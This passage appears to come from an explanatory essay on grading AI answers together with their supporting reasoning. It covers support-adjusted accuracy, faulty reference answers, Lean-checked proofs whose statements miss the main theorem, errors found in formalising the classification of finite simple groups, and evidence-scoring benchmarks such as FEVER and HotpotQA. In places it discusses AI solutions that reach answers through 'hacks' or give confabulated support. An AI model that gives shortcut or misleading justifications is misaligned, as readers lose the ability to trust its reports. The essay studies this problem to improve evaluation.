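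Checking answers is also quick and consistent. Ren and colleagues accepted a numerical answer if it was within 5% of the reference and a formula if it was algebraically equivalent. Judging whether a solution was a hack was much harder, and their panel of judges agreed with the experts on only 75.4% of the solutions.

Grading the support can also penalize good work. The solution that found the six primes by searching proved its answer, but it counted as a hack and would get no credit under the support-adjusted score. That may be right for a test of number theory, but it would make little sense for someone who just needs the primes.

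Reference answers can be wrong too. Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the questions they sampled had a wrong reference answer or conditions that nothing could satisfy. In two cases, the first judge had flagged a solution as suspicious when the model was struggling with a faulty problem. These defects affect both answer-only scores and support-adjusted accuracy, because both depend on comparing the model's answer with the reference answer.

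The argument's weakness is that people often ask a model because they can't check the answer themselves. They then have to depend on the model's past accuracy or on its explanation. Past accuracy is useful if the new question resembles the old ones, but it is only an average, so they can't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

### Computer-checked proofs

In computer-checked mathematics, a program checks the proof as well as the answer. Mathematicians write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. An invalid proof of a true theorem would fail. This removes most of the problem that human reviewers and judge models face, because nobody has to decide whether an argument is convincing.

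People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would not accept any proof of it.

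A more common risk is that a proof is valid but proves something other than the main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, so this was not confabulated support. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could still wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the main theorem, just as a real citation that supports a different claim could mislead a reader.

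Lean also lets authors leave placeholders for missing proofs or add their own assumptions, so a reader should check for both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

#### Errors in a human proof of a true theorem

Computer checking has also found flawed support for true results in work by humans. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

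In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a complete Lean proof that dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of its staff. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables, or conditions missing from a statement. The team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

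The most substantial problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for the theorem and describes the alternative route they used. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. In the terms used for AI answers, this was a correct answer with flawed support, and the flawed proof had passed expert review.

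Thirty-four departures in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages, but that isn't a flawed-support rate, because nobody has counted how many separate results were affected. The comparison is also limited because the human authors had decades to correct their work, while most of the AI solutions in the studies above were first attempts. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat every false step as a sign that the conclusion was a guess. Under the strictest grading rules, a solution would fail for omitting a condition, even if a specialist could add it in one line.

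### Scoring the answer and the evidence together

Benchmarks that require both an answer and evidence for it predate today's chatbots. *FEVER*, published in 2018 by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, has about 185,000 claims based on Wikipedia. A system has to label each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information, and find the sentences that justify either of the first two labels. The best system in the original paper labelled 50.9% of the claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.9% when it also needed the right evidence for a label to count.

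The test's three labels were equally common, and one of them, "not enough information", required no evidence. A system that gave this label to every claim would have scored 33.3%, higher than the best system in the paper.

The reference evidence was also incomplete. When expert annotators reviewed a sample without a time limit, they found that the original annotators had identified only about 72% of the relevant evidence. A system could therefore cite a relevant sentence and get no credit. The biomedical benchmark OpenBioRQ had the opposite problem, because most of the sampled citations in its reference answers did not support their claims.

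*HotpotQA*, also from 2018, has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and a system must identify the sentences containing those facts. With a short list of paragraphs to search, the paper's baseline system gave exactly the right answer to about 45% of the questions, but it gave both the right answer and exactly the right set of sentences for only about 12%. One harmless extra sentence counts as a failure under that rule, so the benchmark also gives partial credit. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the system used those sentences to reach its answer.

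Open-ended arguments are much harder to grade than sentences selected from a list, so newer benchmarks depend on experts or judge models. For MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues had experts write out the reasoning each question needs, so that a judge model could compare a response with it. This makes judging easier, but experts have to write the reasoning for every new question, and a valid argument that takes another route may lose marks. IneqMath and CoT-Pass@K avoid that work by relying on judge models alone.

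The results then depend on how researchers instruct the judge. When Park and colleagues had models look for missing steps in explanations, the models caught 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the possible types of error. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. With a prompt aimed at missing steps, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. Two benchmarks could therefore score the same solutions very differently because their prompts differ.

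Better prompts can't make up for knowledge the judge lacks. To spot the shortcut in the thallium problem, for example, a judge has to calculate how much metal the rival compounds contain. Ren and colleagues found that such errors accounted for most of the remaining disagreements with experts in chemistry and physics. They recommend support-adjusted accuracy for benchmarks that test derivations, but not for those that test recall. For a mixed benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam, they advise auditing each subject separately.
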